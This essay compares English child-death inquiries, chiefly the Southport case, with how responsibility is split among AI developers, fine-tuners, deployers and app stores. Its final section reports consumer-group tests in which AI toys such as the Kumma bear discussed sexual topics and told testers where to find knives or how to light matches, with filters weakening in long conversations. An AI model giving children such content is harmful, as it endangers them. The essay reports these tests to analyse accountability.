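# Lessons from child protection inquiries for assigning responsibility across the AI supply chain

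## How child-death inquiries work and how AI products are built

In England, councils, the police, the National Health Service and schools share the work of protecting children from abuse and neglect. When a child they knew dies, someone usually goes back through the records to work out what each body knew and did, and often each had only part of the information. AI products also depend on several organisations, which together make up the AI supply chain. One company trains a model, another may retrain it, another builds an app around it, and another runs the store that carries the app. If the product harms someone, people ask much the same questions as they do after a child's death about who should have acted and who is responsible now that nobody did. Writers on child protection and writers on AI law have mostly worked separately, so the comparison between the two fields is largely inference,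 though each field has plenty of documented experience.

### The agencies around a child at risk

The council carries the central legal duty. Under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, if a council has reasonable cause to suspect that a child in its area is suffering significant harm, or is likely to, it must make enquiries and decide whether to step in. Its social workers do this work. Section 17 sets a lower threshold for a "child in need", meaning a child who is disabled or is unlikely to reach a reasonable level of health or development without services. For these children, the council's job is mainly to assess and help.

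The other agencies contribute information and have some powers of their own. Police officers investigate crimes and can remove a child in an emergency. Doctors, midwives and health visitors see injuries and missed appointments, and every provider of NHS-funded care should have a named doctor and a named nurse for child safeguarding. Teachers see most children on most weekdays. The rules for all of them are in *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026*, the government's statutory guidance, which agencies must follow unless exceptional circumstances arise.

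A referral tells the council that someone is worried about a child. Anyone can make one, including a neighbour. The council then has one working day to acknowledge it, and a qualified social work manager decides whether to respond with emergency protection, section 47 enquiries, a section 17 assessment, or something less. An assessment should take no more than 45 working days. The council should tell the referrer what it decided, and a referrer who disagrees should keep pressing the council. Formally, then, a teacher's responsibility does not end with making a referral.

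It is hard to say who is in charge of protecting children in a given area. Each council has a director of children's services, who is an official, and a lead member, who is an elected councillor, and both answer for the council's own work. But the council is also one of three "safeguarding partners", alongside the police and the local NHS board. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, the national body that oversees case reviews, describes accountability for local arrangements as shared equally by the three in its *Guidance for Safeguarding Partners* (2025). Schools are not safeguarding partners, even where a teacher knows the child best. A health body must help the council with its social care work only where that fits with the health body's own duties, and some agencies can refuse when a council asks them to help with services for a child in need.

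### Four ways of examining a death

The same death can lead to a case review, a public inquiry, an inquest and a trial, but only the trial can determine guilt or liability.

The case review is the routine, local form of inquiry. The council notifies the national Panel within five working days of learning about the incident. The safeguarding partners then have 15 working days for a rapid review, which gathers the basic facts and any urgent lessons. If they think there is more to learn, they commission a full local child safeguarding practice review, due within six months of that decision. The Panel can also order a national review. Under *Working Together*, reviews are "not conducted to hold individuals, organisations, or agencies to account". Employers, professional regulators and the courts do that, sometimes while the review is still running. Reviewers are supposed to hear from the staff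 involved without making them fear blame for actions taken in good faith.

The Transparency Project (2025), a charity that explains the family courts, describes the scale of the review into the death of Sara Sharif, a Surrey girl whose father murdered her. Two independent reviewers, Jane Wonnacott and Russell Wate, drew on more than 40 practitioners, two sets of neighbours and family members, including her father. Their report, published in November 2025, has eight central findings and 15 recommendations, some for Surrey and some for national government.

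A public inquiry is larger and rarer, and ministers usually call one after a scandal. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) describes people's hope that an inquiry will do what no other process has done, uncover the truth, perhaps name who was responsible, and stop it happening again. But under section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, an inquiry panel cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. It can still report facts from which readers might infer liability, such as exactly what a named manager failed to do. Officials conceded in the commentary on the Act that people often feel strongly that an inquiry should say who is to blame, but they answered that inquiries are not courts.

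An inquest has an even narrower scope. The coroner or jury must determine who died, how, when and where they died, and the medical cause, according to the Chief Coroner's *Conclusions*. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, they may not word these findings in a way that appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability.

A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed an offence, and a civil court decides whether a defendant owes compensation. After a child's death, the defendant in a criminal trial is usually a parent or carer, and *Working Together* treats criminal proceedings against professionals as exceptional. The processes that examine most closely how agencies worked together cannot punish those agencies or order them to pay compensation.

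### From Maria Colwell to the present system

The current arrangements built up over half a century, mostly in response to particular deaths.

- 1974: The inquiry into the death of Maria Colwell, aged seven, reported. According to the paediatrician Peter Sidebotham (2012), in *What do Serious Case Reviews achieve?*, it led to formal child protection procedures between agencies, to local committees to oversee them, and to a child protection register.
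- 1988: The government introduced case reviews in the first edition of *Working Together*. Dickens, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Serious case reviews 1998 to 2019*, recount that the aim was to finish each one within two or three weeks. One of its objectives was to judge whether decisions and actions had been reasonable and responsible.
- 1999: A new edition dropped that objective. The stated aims were now to find lessons about how local agencies worked together, and to act on them.
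- 2003: Lord Laming reported on the death of Victoria Climbié, aged eight, in Haringey, north London, in February 2000. As Southampton City Council's *Working Together to Safeguard Children* explains, a government policy paper followed, and then the Children Act 2004, which placed safeguarding duties on all the main agencies.
- 2011: After another outcry, over the death of the toddler Peter Connelly, Professor Eileen Munro completed a government-commissioned review of child protection. Munro wanted reviews to look past individual mistakes to the systems that made those mistakes likely.
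- 2017 to 2019: Parliament created the national Panel and the three safeguarding partners. Local child safeguarding practice reviews replaced the old serious case reviews.
- 2026: The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act provided for a multi-agency child protection team in every council area and brought schools and childcare settings automatically into local arrangements. The Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection* (2026) gave September 2026 as the start date for a new duty to share information.

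Reviews were originally used both to judge conduct and to learn from it, but in 1999 the job of judging moved elsewhere.

The reviewed cases are also unusual. Dickens and colleagues count 235 serious case reviews in the final period, 2017 to 2019, while councils received more than 650,000 referrals in 2018–19 alone. Local culture affects which cases get a full review, since "serious" harm is partly a matter of interpretation. Sidebotham points out that most children who suffer serious or fatal maltreatment were not previously known to child protection services. Reviews can show in detail how joint work breaks down, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because nobody writes a comparable report on the thousands of referrals that went well.

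### One AI product, from training to the user

Take an invented but fairly ordinary product: a chat app for ten-year-olds that helps with homework and talks to them about their day.

The supply chain starts with the developer, the company that trains the underlying model on a very large body of text and tests it before release. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers know about their models' limitations and failure modes but do not know how others will use the models. Our developer may not know that children are involved. It can retrain the model or withdraw it. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, it may also see some of the traffic and can cut a customer off. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it has little control over the copies.

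The fine-tuner then trains the model further to change its behaviour, in this case on friendly conversations aimed at children. The fine-tuner sees its own training data and test results but rarely the developer's training data, and it may not notice that the extra training has weakened a safeguard the developer built in.

The deployer is the company whose name is on the app. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, sets the age checks and filters, and decides whether the app remembers what a child said last week and whether it ever alerts a parent. It can usually keep logs of the conversations, but it mostly can't look inside the model to find out why it answered as it did. Reed and colleagues note that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, but customise the models for the settings where harm happens.

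The platform is the app store, which can refuse the app or take it down. It sees the listing, the age rating and the complaints, but it doesn't normally see the conversations.

The user, here a child, comes last in the chain and sees every word of the conversation, but can change almost nothing except by closing the app. Reed and colleagues add the recipient, who experiences the effects of an AI's action but had no part in producing it. That might be a classmate the app has given advice about.

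In practice, one company may train the model, build the app and run the store. The names for these roles also vary. Reed and colleagues do not list fine-tuners or platforms separately. They use "deployer" for any firm that adapts a model for a particular use, and one chain can contain several. In the EU's AI Act, the developer of an AI system is its "provider", and the "deployer" is the organisation that puts the system to use. Reed and colleagues would call that organisation the user.

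Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation supposed to manage a risk may never learn of it. First, companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Second, a company may not realise that it has created a risk. Third, the risk may arise only when the companies' work is combined. In the invented app, suppose the fine-tuner makes the model warmer and the deployer adds a long memory. Each change might look harmless when tested alone, but together they might give a lonely child a reason to stop talking to anyone else. Honest disclosure by either company would not have revealed this risk beforehand, because neither had anything to disclose.

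Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would still leave the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, but would have regulators take more account of the AI's suppliers. Microsoft, one of those suppliers, funded the research.

No company in the invented chain has the role that the council has in child protection. Unless a statute or contract requires it, none has a duty like the one in section 47 to find out what the others know.

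### Three things "responsibility" can mean

People who demand that somebody "take responsibility" may be asking for quite different things.

Responsibility may mean a duty to act, which applies before any harm is done. The council's section 47 duty is one example, and a law requiring a developer to test a model before release would be another. Responsibility may also mean an obligation to explain. Each police and crime commissioner, for instance, must hold the local chief constable to account for how the force carries out its duties to safeguard children, so the chief constable has to explain the force's actions to the commissioner. Or it may mean liability to pay, which a court imposes after the harm.

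The three often occur separately. A public inquiry can spend months getting explanations from people who will never pay anything. A company's insurer may pay in full for a harm that nobody ever explains. A social worker can fail in a duty without causing any harm, in which case outsiders usually never hear of it. I suspect much of the argument about AI goes wrong because one side is talking about who should compensate the victim and the other about who should have run the test.

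### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands". Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson accepted neither of two common solutions. Holding the person at the top responsible is simple, but that person may never have known of the decision. Holding the whole group responsible makes a clerk who objected as responsible as the minister who insisted. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what each contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

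In the University of Cambridge's *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023), the computer scientist Jatinder Singh applies the phrase to AI, describing "many hands" as a growing concern because each company in a supply chain sees a different part of it. Singh's colleague Jennifer Cobbe, who works on technology law, adds that the contributors and what they do can change quickly, which makes it hard to identify who might be responsible when something fails.

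Thompson's officials worked for one government, so the easy answer was to hold the person at the top responsible. A council and a police force have no common manager locally, and the companies in an AI supply chain may be linked only by contracts. In these cases, there may be no person at the top until someone creates the position.

There are four proposals for who should answer when an AI product does harm. The first is to name a single accountable owner, an organisation or person who must make sure that somebody assesses and manages the risk, and who answers if nobody does. The second is to divide the duties by role, so that each company deals with the risks it can see and change. The third is to make every contributor liable for the whole loss, so that an injured person could recover it all from any one of them and the companies would settle their shares among themselves. The fourth is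 to put learning before blame, because people who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet about what went wrong.

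## What the inquiries keep finding

The choice between these proposals depends on what usually goes wrong, and inquiries are the most detailed record of that. The fullest recent example is the inquiry into an attack in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old walked into a children's dance and yoga class there with a kitchen knife and killed three girls: Bebe King (six), Elsie Dot Stancombe (seven) and Alice da Silva Aguiar (nine). He seriously injured eight other girls and two adults.

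Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired Court of Appeal judge, chaired the public inquiry that followed. In April 2026 the Southport Inquiry (2026) published its first-phase report, in which Fulford refers to the killer only as AR. In most child-death cases the child known to the agencies is the victim, but in Southport it was the killer. Even so, the organisations that dealt with AR from the age of 13 were the ones that protect children, and they used the same guidance, referral routes and meetings as in other child protection cases.

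### A risk with no owner

In October 2019 AR told the children's helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he thought had bullied him. Two Lancashire police officers visited him that night. He admitted taking a knife to school about ten times and said he would have used it "if things got to a certain point with the bully". The school, Range High, expelled him. On 11 December he went back with a hockey stick he had modified as a weapon and a kitchen knife in his backpack, looking for the same boy. When staff chased him, he attacked another pupil at random. The Southport Inquiry treats that day as the point at which every agency should have concluded that AR was highly dangerous to others. Fulford found nothing in the next five years to suggest that the danger had fallen.

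When lawyers at the hearings asked who had been responsible for that risk, witnesses from the agencies gave different answers. Only the youth justice service accepted any responsibility, and only for assessing the risk during the ten months of AR's court order.

This was partly due to how the system was designed. Three multi-agency frameworks might have dealt with AR, and each had its own test for which cases to take. Prevent, the government's programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism, looked for signs of radicalisation. Child protection looked for harm to the child. Early help, the council's voluntary family support service, tried to stop family problems from getting worse. A separate scheme manages dangerous offenders in the community, but it mainly takes people with serious convictions and was never likely to accept a boy of 13. Fulford writes that AR's risk to others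 "fell between their respective remits".

Six days after the hockey stick attack, council social workers brought together mental health staff, two police forces, Prevent and both of AR's schools. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), a review by the programme's interim commissioner, records that they heard AR's own account of his plan to hit his victim with the stick and finish him off with the knife. They concluded that the family needed support, but that there was no evidence that AR or his brother was at risk of significant harm. That was a sensible application of the legal test for child protection, but nobody at the meeting was responsible for assessing how much danger other children were in.

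In January 2020 a forensic mental health team, which specialises in young people who may be dangerous, held its own meeting. Someone said that The Acorns School, the unit for excluded pupils that had taken AR in, had been left "holding the baby!" Those present did not name a lead agency.

In the winter of 2019, many of the important facts in the Southport case were in one room, but the Southport Inquiry shows how quickly they dispersed. By March 2020, the youth justice worker who rated AR's risk of serious harm as "medium" did not appear to know that AR had said he meant to use the knives. By 2022, information was not reaching the right people. No agency was in charge of the risk, so none had the job of keeping its history together.

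### How the case moved on

Over the next two years, services stepped back one after another, usually for a reason that made some sense on its own.

| Date | Service | Why it stepped back |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | NHS child mental health | The school's referral indicated no mental health problem |
| January 2020 | Prevent | No terrorism concern, and other agencies were involved |
| March 2020 | Council social care | Meetings had found no risk of serious harm to AR himself, so early help could take over |
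| March 2020 | Forensic mental health | It could add nothing until AR had an autism diagnosis |
| January 2021 | Youth justice | The court order had ended, and the latest assessment put his risk at "low" |
| February and May 2021 | Prevent | No sign of extremist ideology |
| March 2022 | Early help | Youth-work sessions had finished and AR seemed calmer |

The forensic team closed the case without carrying out a structured assessment of AR's risk to others. The diagnosis came that December. In April 2022, after another knife incident, AR's mental health service still did not refer him back to the forensic team.

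Lancashire police repeatedly treated their role as over once an officer had reported a concern to the council's safeguarding hub, the team that sorts incoming reports about children. They did so even when officers kept returning to the same house. The hub did not routinely tell the police what it had done with the reports. Under national guidance, a referrer who disagrees with the council's decision should keep pressing, but officers cannot do that if they never hear the decision. According to the Southport Inquiry, the force's community safety team also took the view in December 2019 that Prevent had become the lead agency as soon as someone made a referral to it.

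Meanwhile, Prevent was relying on everyone else. When it receives a referral, police check their intelligence records and a counter-terrorism case officer makes an initial assessment, which a supervisor approves. If a case passes, more information is gathered, and the case may then go to a Channel panel, a multi-agency meeting that can offer the person a mentor and a support plan. The Acorns School referred AR three times, and each time police closed the case without passing it to a panel.

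According to Anderson, the school made its first referral in December 2019, citing the knives, AR's graphic comments about violence and his searches for school shootings. A joint assessment team recommended that a Channel panel consider the case. The case officer and supervisor kept it with the police instead, and two officers visited AR at home, where he expressed no extremist views. The case officer noted that he was extremely vulnerable and needed support from agencies "already in place". Police closed the case on 31 January 2020, with no record of whether they had received his school search history or anything from his electronic devices.

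The second referral, in early 2021, was about social media posts on Colonel Gaddafi, the former Libyan leader. The posts were mild, as the school said, and mattered mainly because of what had come before. But someone had misspelt AR's surname on the Prevent database, and the supervisor wrote that no earlier referral was visible, even though the same case officer had handled the first one.

In April 2021 the school wrote again, worried by AR's interest in the London Bridge attack, the IRA and the Israel-Palestine conflict. The database entry misspelt his surname in a new way. This time officers recognised a repeat referral, but according to a note it was possibly a knee-jerk reaction to Prevent's advice that the school could refer him again if it had more concerns. The supervisor was satisfied that AR had enough support. According to another entry, his education, health and care plan (a legal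 document setting out the help a child with special needs should get) would deal with his vulnerabilities. Police closed the referral in May. Exchanges that month between AR's father, the school and the mental health service led to heavy rewording of the plan, including its description of his risk to others.

The three refusals are not very damning on their own, since police judged 87% of the people referred to Prevent in 2023–24 unsuitable for Channel and sent most of them to other services. The case against these decisions rests on the assessment team's advice at the time, the unfinished enquiries, and Fulford's finding that police should have passed the case to a panel each time on the information they ought to have had. A panel would not have guaranteed a better outcome. Anderson also reviewed the case of Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021. A Channel panel had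 taken Ali on years earlier and assigned him a mentor. The police had commissioned seven sessions, but the mentor met him only once and nobody insisted on the rest.

The council, for its part, repeatedly moved AR's case to lower levels of support. After the hockey stick attack it raised the case from early help to social care, whose social workers have legal duties and powers, but within three months it had "stepped down" the case to early help again. Early help was the service least able to insist on anything, because it depends on the family's consent. In November 2020 AR's father refused to let it share its assessment with social care or the youth justice service, which he saw as responsible for punishing his son, and the caseworker agreed not to. The Southport Inquiry found that early help repeatedly closed the case although its work had made little or no difference.

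### 17 March 2022

On 17 March 2022, three days after early help closed the case for the last time, AR was due to visit his next school, Presfield High. Instead he went missing with a kitchen knife. His father called the police, who found AR on a bus. AR told the officers he had wanted to stab someone so that his social media accounts would be deleted, and mentioned making poison.

Two probationary constables were largely left to deal with the incident, and they took AR home. The force opened an investigation into the knife but quickly closed it, attributing his conduct to his mental health.

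Two months earlier AR had ordered castor beans, the raw material for the poison ricin, along with chemicals and laboratory equipment from Amazon. The previous summer he had downloaded a document containing an al-Qaeda training manual. Fulford concludes in the Southport Inquiry report that agencies with even a barely adequate grasp of AR's history would have had him arrested that day, and that police would then in all probability have searched the house and found the ricin materials and the manual. Of all the missed chances in the case, this one requires the fewest guesses about what would have happened, because AR had the knife on him, had told the police what it was for, and had the evidence at home.

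Better sharing between agencies would not have fully fixed this, because the constables' own force already held some of the missing history. Lancashire officers had heard AR say, at his home in October 2019, that he would have used a knife at school.

Over the next three weeks, at least five more groups of people learned parts of the story. A mental health worker saw AR the day after the incident. AR talked about wanting to be arrested but didn't mention the knife, and the worker recorded no change in his risk. One of the constables sent the council's hub a high-risk referral. Hub staff tried to reach AR's mother, got no response and closed the case. A council worker who interviews children after they go missing visited AR knowing little about what had happened, and AR suggested that he had not had a weapon. His psychiatrist knew about the knife, but nobody had told her service that he had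 talked about stabbing someone or about poison. The Acorns School asked the mental health service for information to update its risk assessment, but the reply left out the details of the incident.

The Acorns School did try to warn Presfield, emailing its full safeguarding record to Presfield's safeguarding lead on 21 March. Presfield School (2025), in its closing submission to the inquiry, accepts that it failed to deal with the email properly. The lead was off sick from that day until 3 May, and was also coping with a close relative's terminal illness. The email had gone to her alone, and Presfield had no system for checking her inbox. She opened the email in September 2024, after the murders.

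In May 2022, with that record still unread, Presfield asked the council for AR's history with social services. The council replied that it needed a parent's consent to provide this unless there was an immediate safeguarding risk.

The unopened email is the most memorable detail in the case, but it may not be the most important. The headteacher told the inquiry that with the full picture, Presfield School would have known that it could not support AR. It would presumably have turned him down, and he would have moved on again. The safeguarding lead accepted that staff might have considered another Prevent referral, but police had already closed three. AR attended only 0.7% of the time he was on the school's roll, so staff had few chances to observe him. They tried to see him, but his parents sent them away, and Lancashire's police and council teams declined to visit. "Short of breaking in I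 don't know how to see this kid," the safeguarding lead wrote to a colleague. The school was defending its reputation when it told the inquiry all this, but a council witness accepted that the council had not responded in substance to the school's many requests for help.

Fulford lists three basic problems besides ownership and information: agencies used AR's autism to excuse his violence, they hardly looked at what he did online, and his parents obstructed them. (He also warns that it would be entirely wrong to link autism in general with violence.) In the last week before the murders, the parents learned that AR was collecting weapons and still meant to carry out an attack, and they told no one. If they had, Fulford writes, AR would not have been free to carry it out. He also finds it "highly likely" that proper arrangements from December 2019 onwards would have prevented the murders. Either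 change might have been enough, so neither the parents nor the agencies can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

The Southport Inquiry found that a few individual staff were outstanding, some were unimpressive and most were in between, but all acted in good faith. Fulford's harshest criticism is of the "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments and closures. He wants the inquiry's second phase to consider putting one agency or structure in charge of such cases.

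### Victoria Climbié, Sara Sharif and Malachi Subecz

Three other cases show information failing at different points.

Victoria Climbié, who died in London in 2000, was known to four social services departments, two police child protection teams and two hospitals, among others. Lord Laming's inquiry counted 12 occasions when someone could have intervened. At one hospital a junior doctor suspected abuse, but a consultant decided that the marks on her skin were scabies, and the police and social workers became less concerned. Haringey council closed her case on the day she died.

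In March 2023 a school in Surrey reported bruising on the face of Sara Sharif, a ten-year-old pupil, and the council closed the referral within days. The next month her father took her out of school to educate her at home. The review published in November 2025 found that council staff set out to visit her on 7 August, the day before she died, but went to the family's old address.

Malachi Subecz, a five-year-old in New Zealand, went to live with his mother's friend when his mother went to prison in 2021. The friend murdered him within five months. A relative had sent the national children's agency a photograph of what looked like a bruise, and the agency took no further action. Staff at his nursery also photographed injuries but did not report them. Dame Karen Poutasi, who reviewed the case for the government in 2022, said he had been invisible to the system at key moments.

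"Failure to share information" is the standard summary of cases like these, but it covers several quite different failures. Malachi's nursery never passed on what it knew. Presfield received a warning and did not open it. In Victoria's case, the police and social workers promptly received the consultant's opinion, but it was wrong. At the December 2019 meeting about AR, people heard the facts and apparently understood them, but left without making anyone responsible for dealing with the danger. A better computer system might have helped Presfield, but it probably would not have helped in Victoria's case.

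### What the overviews of reviews found

Researchers who read many reports together find the same complaints. *Beyond Blame* (1993), by the psychiatrist Peter Reder and his colleagues Sylvia Duncan and Moira Gray, examined 35 British inquiries into child deaths, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. It focused on how the family and the professionals affected one another more than on individual mistakes. In one pattern, people deferred to whoever had the highest status, even when someone more junior knew the child better. The consultant's role in Victoria's case, seven years later, fits this pattern well. In another, groups of professionals settled into opposing views of a family and stopped listening to each other. The book also described "disguised compliance", in which parents cooperate just enough to keep professionals at a distance.

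From 1998 the government paid for nine regular overviews of England's serious case reviews. The first two each sampled 40 cases, because there was no central record of how many reviews existed. The other seven had information on nearly every case, more than 1,700 in all, and researchers chose a smaller group from each period for close reading. Dickens and colleagues looked back over all nine and found the same criticisms throughout: poor assessments, weak communication between agencies, too little challenge between professionals, and staff losing sight of the child. They also quote the overview covering 2005 to 2007, which warned, well before anyone emailed Presfield, that electronic systems can give false reassurance that someone has received and understood a message.

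The last of the nine shows how this research works. It covered 235 reviews from 2017 to 2019, but the team could get only 166 finished reports. Criminal investigations had delayed some of the rest, and local bodies had withheld others, mainly to protect surviving relatives. Researchers read all 166 and recorded basic facts about each family. They then analysed 49 in detail, chosen to illustrate particular topics, such as neglect or sexual abuse within the family. Nearly a hundred practitioners and managers discussed the issues at two online events. This is a good way to find out how things go wrong, but a sample chosen to illustrate neglect cannot be used to estimate how common neglect is.

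Some of the same researchers are cautious about treating the main findings as settled, even though so many reviews agree. Dickens, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Re-envisaging professional curiosity and challenge*, point out that reviews tend to echo one another and reuse earlier explanations. Their main example is "lack of professional curiosity", meaning that staff were too ready to accept what they were told. Reviewers often give this as the reason for poor practice without asking what made it hard to be curious in that case, such as an overwhelming workload, a frightening parent or a senior colleague nobody liked to question. If reviewers have read earlier reviews and picked up their vocabulary, a hundred reports with the same finding are weaker evidence than a hundred independent observations.

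The inquiries still have some value. Dickens and colleagues note that inspections and other research find similar weaknesses in assessment and information exchange, so reviewers are not simply inventing them after a death. But if these weaknesses are also common in ordinary work, where most children survive, it is harder to tell what part they play in the deaths.

### The cases nobody reviews

According to the Department for Education, a council must notify the national Panel when a child dies or suffers serious harm and the council knows or suspects abuse or neglect. The reviews therefore start with a bad outcome and look back at what led to it.

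Reviewing only the cases where children came to serious harm can't show whether a mistake made harm more likely. Suppose 10,000 children face similar risks, 20 come to serious harm, and reviewers find that in 15 of those 20 cases one agency failed to tell another something important. If agencies made the same mistake in 7,500 of the 10,000 cases, the rate of harm was 0.2% with or without it (15 of 7,500 and 5 of 2,500), so the mistake made no difference. If they made it in only 1,000 cases, the rate was 1.5% with the mistake and about 0.06% without it, a roughly 27-fold difference. Reviewers would have produced the same 20 reports in both scenarios.

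Even the second result would be inconclusive, because families who move often, miss appointments and turn visitors away are harder to keep records on, and their children may be in more danger for other reasons.

The same problem affects a much-quoted statistic from an analysis by the Panel, that 84% of families in reviewed cases were already known to children's social care. McManus and Ball (2026) cite it in *When every agency knows a child but no one sees the danger*, written after the murder of Preston Davey, a 13-month-old whose adoptive father killed him after at least ten contacts with professionals in nine weeks.

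The 84% figure is good evidence against the explanation that most of these children were unknown to the state. It also puts a rough limit on what social care could have achieved by handling the families it knew better. Even perfect handling would not have directly helped the other 16%, whom somebody would first have had to find.

The share of these families known to social care, 84% here, can rise because detection improves. If teachers, doctors and neighbours spotted and reported every child in serious danger, some of those children would still come to harm, and all of them would be known to social care, so the figure would be 100%. The 84% is therefore not evidence that social care failed that share of families, or that contact with social workers is a bad sign.

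"Known" is also a very broad term. A family can count as known because of a single referral years ago that led to nothing. Dickens and colleagues report that in the 2017 to 2019 reviews, 57% of the children had an open case with social care when the incident happened, 19% had a closed one and 23% had never been known. Only a minority had ever been on a child protection plan, the formal arrangement for children whom agencies believe to be at continuing risk of significant harm. This helps explain how Sidebotham could say that most seriously maltreated children were unknown to child protection services, even though most families in the reviews are known to social care.

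The way cases are reported may also inflate the 84% figure. A council only has to report a case if it knows or suspects abuse, and it probably suspects abuse sooner in a family it already has a file on. In its *Annual Report 2023 to 2024*, the Panel warns that councils report inconsistently and says it believes some serious incidents go unreported. If the missing cases mostly involve previously unknown families, the true share is below 84%.

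Judging how well social care protects the children it knows requires knowing what share of them come to harm. Dickens and colleagues can work this out for children on child protection plans. Of the 168,640 children who went onto a plan during the period of the last overview, 40 died or suffered serious harm while on it, according to the reviews, or about one in 4,200. The researchers conclude that children on plans are generally well protected from further serious harm, and they worry more about children just below the threshold for a plan. They may well be right, but nobody knows how many of the children on plans would have come to serious harm without one.

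## Where similar failures occur between AI companies, and where the comparison fails

AI toys are a good place to look for failures like those in the Southport case, because several companies contribute to each toy and outside testers have recorded what the toys say. *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), was the first of the group's yearly toy surveys to cover AI chatbots. PIRG has tested more of them since.

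### The Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, sold by FoloToy, a Singapore company. In November 2025 it ran on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) describes what PIRG's researchers heard from it, including talk of sexual fetishes and instructions for lighting a match. The bear also told them where to find knives and pills. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, the researchers introduced the sexual topic themselves at one point. Their tests therefore show what the bear would say if someone steered the conversation toward such topics, but not how often a child would hear it.

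Futurism reported that OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models because FoloToy had broken OpenAI's policies. FoloToy had first said it would withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its toys and promised a company-wide safety audit. FoloToy later said it had strengthened its content filters and sent new safety rules to the toys through its cloud system. The toys were back on sale before the end of the month.

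It was much less clear whose model FoloToy's toys now used. Futurism found that the company's customer portal offered two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model, which suggested that the suspension was already over. But eNCA reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that FoloToy's claim might be false, that it might have opened another account under a new name, or that it might be using one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes. OpenAI did not clear this up. Four months after the suspension, parents still had no reliable way to find out which company's model their child's toy used.

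PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 survey. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the Kumma bear had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, but two other toys failed. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives around the house. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on.

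FoloToy and Alilo had both faced bad publicity, and only FoloToy's toy passed when retested. FoloToy had also lost its model supplier, which may have made it take safety more seriously. But it changed its safety rules and perhaps its model between the two tests, so outsiders can't tell which change led to the better result.

### Five companies' sign-up checks

Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that after the first Kumma tests, OpenAI said its rules "apply to every developer using our API" and that it monitors and enforces them. (A customer's software uses the API to send text to a model and receive the reply.) Landymore reports that OpenAI had also said keeping minors safe was the toymakers' responsibility. A model developer can reasonably leave that job to toymakers if it knows who they are and has some idea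 whether they can do it.

PIRG's R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich tested the sign-up processes of five AI companies for *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, published in March 2026, to see what the companies ask new customers. Four asked for basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number, but nothing substantive about the customer's plans. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot simulating a teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

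| Company | Its age rule | Asked about use by minors | Testers built the bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chatbot users must be at least 13 | No | Yes |
| Google | Developers may not use its AI in products for minors | No | Yes |
| Meta | Chatbot users must be at least 13 | No | No |
| xAI | Chatbot users must be at least 13 | No | No |
| Anthropic | Chatbot users must be at least 18 | Yes | Yes |

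Anthropic's question did not keep the bear off its platform. Asking may still be useful, because the answers would give a developer a list of customers to check on later. Cross told Landymore that if she were an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

This was a small test by a group that campaigns on the issue, and a developer can also catch problems after sign-up. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its customers' traffic with classifiers, programs that automatically flag suspect material. The simulated bear was never sold, so it might never have triggered them. But Kumma was sold to real customers, and OpenAI announced its suspension only after PIRG had published.

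Developers may not know that a toy uses their model. PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading AI models, including at least five that supposedly used Google's Gemini. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that when reporters asked OpenAI about Alilo's bunny, the company said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. Alilo might have been buying access through another company, or the advertising might have been wrong.

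Lancashire police similarly treated their role as over once they had reported AR to the council, but they had at least contacted the body they were relying on. If Alilo's toy did use an OpenAI model, OpenAI was relying on a company it had never dealt with to protect three-year-olds.

In a letter to supporters, PIRG's president, Faye Park (2026), argued that AI companies should not be able to "outsource something as important as child safety" to companies nobody knows anything about. Preventing this would give developers a reason to ask more questions, but on its own it wouldn't show them what a toymaker had built or how a toy behaved after an hour of conversation.

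### What the shop could see

On 23 November 2026, more than 150 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 of these toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. According to Daily Voice, one plush bunny sold for ages three and up could link to ChatGPT, which bars children under 13. Amazon staff could have spotted these contradictions without testing the toys, because they were on the pages customers saw.

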